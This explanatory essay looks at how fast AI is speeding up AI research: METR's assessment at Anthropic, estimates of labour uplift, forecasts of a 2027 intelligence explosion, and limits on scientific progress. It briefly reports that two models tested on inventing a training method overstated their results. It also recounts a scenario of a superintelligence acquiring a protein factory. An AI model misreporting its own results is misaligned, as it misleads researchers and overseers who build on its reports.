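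### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of the loop's current strength comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

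METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026) write in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the exact figure depends on the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times |
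| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate was lower with all developers included, which METR said may be because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

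Outsiders cannot see all of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of the speed-up was about 1.7 times, and that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised it to 1.9. He argues that the result should have surprised few people, but it did surprise some who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

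Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed that approach, and a similar human invention could have caused a later acceleration.

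METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most here.

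One reason to trust METR's reading of the evidence is that it openly criticised the redactions, although it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future as a result. One reason for caution is that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A single team's reading of secret evidence is weaker support than a result others can reproduce, though none of this suggests that the central estimate is biased.

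METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

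### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to supply half of the growth, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

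Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra concludes, with great uncertainty, that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers about ten times the labour they would otherwise have, as if they had ten days to work for each day that passes. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

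Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. The result depends on how much of a researcher's work is coding. In a simple version of the calculation, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the output if coding is half the work, and twice the output if it is a third. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer or worse code.

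A small experiment avoids both self-reports and counts of code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from a change of model, but the task had a clear target that a computer could measure, and the study was a pilot.

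### What METR's result implies about chips

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies these feedback loops at the research organisation Forethought, examines how far the METR assessment supports an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models.

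He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress in capability increased labour far more than he expected. He has also become slightly more optimistic about the third stage. If AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than he assumed, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

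Chips matter most at the second stage, where Davidson has changed his mind only a little. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, as the *σ* of about zero in Whitfill and Wu's second model roughly implies. But the result is compatible with a milder bottleneck that limits progress to several times its present pace, which Davidson finds more plausible anyway. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster.

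An account from Anthropic weakens one form of the argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have usually been too high. If models can improve that much without enormous training runs, a limit on the size of those runs matters less. Researchers would also have sped up by less than Cotra suggests. If algorithms supply nearly all progress, doubling total progress takes only about twice the algorithmic progress and, by Cotra's square rule, about four times the labour before allowing for harder ideas.

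However, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if chips are needed mainly for experiments rather than the final training run, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests. In that case the bottleneck is real, but it depends on the total number of chips a company has.

Better models bring in more money, which companies can spend on more chips. This adds an economic loop to the technical one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The economic loop is slower than a software-only loop because it requires building factories, power lines and data centres. It can also meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

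### Inventing a new training method

METR measured how fast people and AI progress together. Finding out whether AI could improve AI without people requires a different test, and Owen reports the first results of one from Epoch AI. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had AI models that had never seen the paper try to invent something as good, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

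GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though not as well as the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

The test has used only one human method so far, and published methods are the successes left after many failed attempts by people. A typical researcher given the same time and money might also fail to match the one used here. Still, 15 and 2 per cent are far below what a self-running loop would need, and a model that overstates its own results could cause errors in later models that build on them.

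These results are compatible with METR's. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing what goes wrong, and AI can speed up all of this while people supply the main ideas. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In Jones's model, the tasks that people still do would limit the speed-up.

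AI's research judgement may be improving. Anthropic compared decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Claude's decision was better 50 per cent of the time for models released in 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than inventing a method, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

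### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

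They start from the premise that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which follows from METR's figures because 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Several simple extrapolations then give dates from the second half of 2027 to mid-2028, and their own model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gives February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, and several use the company's own figures. The model also has a poor record of forecasting speed-ups. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. Such a large surprise is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but also to distrust a precise date. If METR's lower estimates are right, much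 of the case for 2027 fails. Davidson says he is less convinced of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues seem to be.

### What faster AI would do for other sciences

Even a complete loop of AI improving AI might make it better at AI research without making it better at biology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. Since developers can reward success only where they can detect it, AI could become far better than people at optimising code while improving slowly in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in fields such as mathematics and computational chemistry and slow progress elsewhere.

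Progress in one narrow area could still spread to others. An AI extremely good at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while it works. Biology would benefit greatly from both, since its data are scarce and expensive.

Even if AI became better than people at every kind of thinking, Amodei's five limits would still apply. He warned in his 2024 essay that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Critics object that he considers only minds slightly better than ours, while an AI that kept improving itself would not stop at the level of a Nobel prizewinner. A far better mind may need one experiment where a human expert needs ten and a child needs a hundred.

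Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes the extreme version of this view, in which a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a company, has the resulting proteins sent to someone who mixes them, and so obtains a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. The plan involves days of laboratory work instead of decades, but it would work only if the proteins worked together more or less the first time. If such a device had 20 parts and each had a 35 per cent chance of working, about the best rate for Claude's recent protein designs, the chance that all 20 worked would be less than one in a billion. If each part had a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all 20 worked would be 82 per cent.

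The dispute is partly about how accurately a very good mind could predict how matter behaves without measuring it. For proteins, prediction has already improved enormously, and testing the parts separately would lower the accuracy needed. Amodei's critics are probably right that he underestimates how many experiments a much better mind could skip in fields like this, where the physics is well understood but hard to calculate. Their argument is weaker for questions like whether a drug causes heart disease after ten years of use, because the answer depends on details of human bodies that nobody has recorded.

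In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make the more moderate case that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labour that AI can supply grows more than 25-fold a year. Once AI does about as much research as people do, its contribution would soon be far larger than theirs, even if it grew much more slowly than that.

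By a rough calculation, fitting a century of productivity growth into a decade would require research effort to reach about a thousand times today's level by the end. At 1.5 per cent a year, productivity grows about 4.5-fold in a century. Achieving that in ten years takes ten times today's research effort at the start. Ideas also get harder to find as productivity rises, so by Bloom and colleagues' published estimate for the US economy, the effort has to grow another hundredfold over the decade. At 25-fold a year, AI's cognitive labour would grow a thousandfold in a little over two years.

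But laboratories and equipment, which that estimate also counts as research effort, don't grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to speed up the building of physical things too, in what they call an industrial explosion. Even if robots doubled the world's laboratory capacity every year, far faster than any industry of that size has ever grown, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years. A century of progress in ten years therefore requires AI to make each discovery with far fewer experiments than people need today.

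## Choosing, checking and absorbing results when ideas are cheap

To make discoveries with fewer experiments, researchers have to choose the experiments well, check the results and decide what to do about them. DeBardeleben expects these tasks to limit how fast science advances once machine reasoning is abundant. He names four things that would stay scarce: selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to experiments, validation of the resulting claims, and institutional choice, meaning decisions by people or bodies that can be held accountable for the outcome.

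His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to measure only two. Researchers then have to link the measurements to calibration records and each sample's history before they can call a composition a success. A project leader may still have to choose between the material they would learn most from and the one an urgent project needs.

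DeBardeleben argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that choosing and checking are largely reasoning, so machines that reason well should make them easy too.

That is a good answer for physical access and institutional choice, but a weaker one for selection and validation. A better model could pick the best two compositions out of 10,000 and trace every measurement back to its calibration record. People would still have to choose between the project's aims, and some claims would still need more measurements. Whether the rest of selection and validation stays scarce depends on how well machines can judge ideas, which researchers have begun to measure.

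### Whether machines can judge ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took puzzles from recent preprints, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate them. This produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three AI models also rated the hypotheses on the same scale. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists', so each model's ratings accounted for at most an eighth of the variation in theirs. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Two of the three models also compared the AI hypotheses with the scientists' own, and both rated the AI hypotheses as more novel.

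Training helped a great deal. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on experts' preferences between pairs of hypotheses. In biology, the model picked the hypothesis the expert preferred 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on whether the question was novelty, feasibility or truth. Human reviewers often disagree too. In a sample of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair only 61 per cent of the time. If one paper in each pair is better and reviewers err independently, each reviewer picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a given reviewer only that often.

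The comparison is loose, because rating ideas about one's own work differs from reviewing a stranger's whole paper. But it suggests that machines could soon choose among ideas about as well as people do, which would make selection less of a lasting bottleneck than DeBardeleben expects. However, the trained model predicts which ideas experts like, and nobody has tested whether the hypotheses it rates highly are more often true. The experts were also cautious. How probable an idea seemed affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as how novel it seemed, and a model trained on their choices would probably reproduce that caution.

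Another weakness was that the models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and in 90.6 per cent of those cases no model did. DeBardeleben warns that all the projects on a list can look sensible yet rest on the same mistaken assumption, and he wants laboratories to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn it. Current models seem unlikely to suggest many such experiments.

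Checking is also harder than it looks because a correct answer can miss the point. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (cpwalker, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's analysis of 200 solutions proposed by its mathematics agent Aletheia. Of these, 68.5 per cent were fundamentally flawed and 6.5 per cent were correct in a meaningful way. The other quarter were technically correct but mostly didn't address the intended question. These proportions are out of date, since OpenAI's October results came from a much stronger model, but a proof checker still can't determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted.

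### How much human effort the machines' work takes

Liang argues that people will remain a bottleneck as long as some fixed share of decisions needs them. In his model, a task consists of *E* decisions. A share *ν* of them are "novel", which means that the agent can't predict what the person wants and has to be told. The person also spends effort on checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces, at a cost per decision of *c*ᵥ, *c*ₑ and *c*ₚ. Total human effort is then

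*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₑ + *c*ₚ) × *E*

If a person has to settle 10 per cent of the decisions and the other terms add another 5 per cent, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of human effort and one with 10,000 takes 1,500. Better agents lower the percentages, but doubling the number of decisions still doubles the effort unless all four terms reach zero.

Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", because the result follows almost directly from five assumptions. Liang assumes that decisions are independent, so one instruction can't settle many of them, and that each decision is either novel or routine, with the novel share fixed. Liang also assumes that checking takes effort in proportion to the output, that people know what they want from the start, and that the agent learns nothing during the task.

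The result is very different without the last assumption. If the chance that the agent needs to ask about its *n*th decision is 1/*n*, the expected number of questions over *E* decisions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*E*, which grows extremely slowly as *E* increases.

| Decisions in the task | Questions if 10% always need a person | Questions if the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.8 |
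| 100,000 | 10,000 | 12.1 |

When Liang wrote in March, no existing system learned like this.

The model may already fail in mathematics, where proofs can be checked automatically. A proof checker removes most of the human effort of checking and correcting. Liang argues that a person would still have to make the novel decisions, since checking an answer doesn't produce the right one. But an agent with a checker can keep trying answers until one passes, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. A mathematician who wants a conjecture proved has no preference about the intermediate steps. Liang accepts elsewhere in the paper that human effort stays constant when people can state the goal fully and a machine can check the result.

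Liang's argument conflates two meanings of "novel". In the formula, it describes a decision where the agent can't guess what the person wants, but Liang then applies it to research where nobody knows the answer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be new to everybody, even though it is clear what people want. The model is more convincing for work where people discover what they want by seeing drafts, such as planning a research programme. Even there, cutting the human effort per decision to a tenth would let the same people direct ten times as much research.

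### More papers and the same progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more output would speed up scientific progress. They say the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They attribute the delay in science largely to readers' limited attention, which Chu and Evans also blamed for slow turnover in large fields.

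They also expect AI to spread errors. They had already collected mistakes in the use of machine learning from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025) describes a typical one, testing a model on data used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Other researchers reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI and found none that had produced a clinically useful tool. Such mistakes can last for years because reviewers rarely look at the code, and often can't. Researchers promised to share their data and code in 1,800 biomedical papers, but in 93 per cent of cases they never did.

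A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay was meant to answer forecasts about future AI but discussed tools like those of July 2025. The objection looks stronger after a year in which machines settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Better models might also find errors faster than people make them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that already use AI to look for flaws in published papers.

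Their evidence of flat progress is also open to dispute. It includes the study of disruptive papers whose data were faulty. They called that finding preliminary in a reply to a reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. And if problems are getting harder, keeping progress level may take more and more papers, so the extra ones weren't necessarily wasted. AI would slow science down only if the additional papers got in the way of good ones. That seems plausible in fields where results are hard to check and careers depend on the number of publications, but much less plausible where a program can reject a bad result.

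### Whether AI narrows science

AI may also draw scientists towards the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify AI use from titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

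To measure the range of topics, they used a program that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. For a batch of papers, they calculated

knowledge extent = greatest distance of any paper from the centre of the batch

Batches of AI papers had a median extent 4.63 per cent smaller than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper, as if many people were working on one popular result without talking to each other. Funding explained little of the narrowing, but data availability seemed to matter a lot.

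The 4.63 per cent is the difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole has shrunk. The most common methods in the AI papers included statistical tools that are decades older than chatbots. Successful scientists may also adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers to allow for this, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause. The estimates also changed a lot before publication. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 response quotes an earlier version in which AI users published only 67 per cent more papers but became leaders four years sooner.

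Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) adds that the narrowing need not be bad. Hao and colleagues agree that concentration can help scientists replicate results and solve central problems sooner, but it may also leave a field stuck with a theory that is only the best among similar theories.

Tests disagree on whether language models produce a narrower range of ideas than people do. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had agents generate 219,655 research ideas from small sets of existing papers. The ideas were 7.5 per cent closer together than human papers in the same areas, with mathematics the only exception among 12 fields. Bao and colleagues, however, found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those of human authors. The tasks may explain the difference, since Bao and colleagues gave the models a puzzle that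 a scientist had already chosen, while Tang and Yang's agents had to find their own. Bao and colleagues suggest that the narrowing may happen when people pick the safe and familiar ideas from a varied list.

AlphaFold had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure was previously unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had a known structure. This fits the explanation based on data, because AlphaFold supplied structures where there had been none. Early drug development has not yet shown the same shift. Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which laboratories determined structures hardly changed, even though individual AlphaFold users submitted many more, so gains for individual scientists don't always add up to a gain for the field.

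The narrowing may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes incremental work easier and so attracts scientists to it, while highly capable AI encourages more novel research. If the models are right, the narrowing may be temporary, but so far this is only a theoretical prediction.

### Too much to read

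METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that the number of new papers posted to the preprint site arXiv in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average, to 743 in July. The daily average rose from 12 to 24, which is more than the 19 or so short papers that one person could read in a day. If journals sent every paper to two reviewers and each spent six hours on it, reviewing July's papers would take about 8,900 hours, compared with 4,500 for January's.

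Institutions had begun to limit submissions before this year's surge. The US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Such limits protect reviewers' time, but they also exclude some good work.

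Other institutions use AI to help reviewers. In a randomised experiment at the 2025 ICLR conference on machine learning, an AI system sent some reviewers suggestions for making their comments clearer or more specific, and 27 per cent of those reviewers revised their reviews. Such feedback improves reviews, but people still have to write just as many. Letting AI make the decisions would save far more time, but untrained AI judges accept nearly everything and favour machine-written ideas, so they would be bad at screening large numbers of machine-written papers.

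Narayanan and Kapoor propose changing what scientists get credit for. If anyone can easily produce a paper, universities may have to stop counting papers and reward work that is harder to automate, such as new theories. Previous attempts to reform these incentives have mostly failed, but they were made when a long list of publications still took years of effort.

### Results that nobody understands

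Even specialists may leave some results unread. Bartosz Naskręcki, the mathematician who predicted that AI would soon solve nearly all current problems, also expected that few of the solutions would be "actually understood by humans at all".

The mathematician William Thurston, whose essay Narayanan and Kapoor quote, would say that this misses the purpose of mathematics, which is to help people understand. Early in his career he proved the main theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up in a way others found hard to follow. Students stopped entering the field because the famous problems had been solved, although many good questions remained. Thurston believed that neighbouring fields advanced more slowly as a result. This is one person's recollection, but it describes how solving problems quickly can hold a subject back.

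In other sciences, understanding is partly a means to something else. A forecaster can use an accurate storm track without knowing how the model found it. But scientists can't always tell a good theory from a bad one by accuracy alone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the planets' movements well by adding circles to the orbits whenever the predictions failed. The Sun-centred theory was no more accurate at first, but it was much simpler. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained on 10 million orbits predicted planets' paths very well without learning the law of gravity.

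A machine-checked theorem that no person understands still counts as progress, because it is true and people and machines can build on it. People may also come to understand it later. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis became far shorter within days, and a model that can find a proof can probably help explain it. The greater danger is that nobody will have a reason to explain it if all the credit goes to whoever solves the problem first.

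People also need practice to keep their judgement. DeBardeleben notes that young scientists learn from routine work which odd results deserve a second look, and that agents may now do that work instead. Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI had on average 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in teams without it, while the drop in senior members was much smaller. If that continues, fewer people in 20 years may be able to tell when a machine is wrong.

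### Delays that people choose

Some human delays exist only because people have too little time, and others exist because people want them. One test is whether anyone would keep the delay if reading and reasoning took no time or effort. Nobody would choose to leave a manuscript in a queue for 17 weeks. But the legal limits Amodei wants on the speed of AI development are meant to slow things down, so they would still have a purpose if thinking were faster.

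Many delays come partly from work a machine could do faster and partly from decisions that people or institutions have to make. An ethics committee has to read long applications, which a machine could do in seconds, but the committee also gives people outside a project the power to reject it. Regulators have to decide how much risk patients should accept. DeBardeleben argues that calculation can describe a risk but can't settle whether it is acceptable, and that an institution must take responsibility because present-day AI agents can't be held to account.

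This is a good reason for a person to approve important decisions, but not for the approval to take months. DeBardeleben suggests letting agents run low-risk experiments by themselves, with a separate review of which results to accept as evidence. The number of important decisions would still be a problem. If a team of agents made 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviewer would get through about 1 per cent of them in an eight-hour day. DeBardeleben cites Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who warn that people in this position may start approving everything by routine; a safeguard that people chose would then disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

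Deliberate delays also do more harm when ideas are easy to produce. If machines produced ten times as many good drugs, a rule that added a year to each approval would keep ten times as many treatments from patients during that year. But people would understand less about how each drug was designed, which would be a reason to test it for longer.
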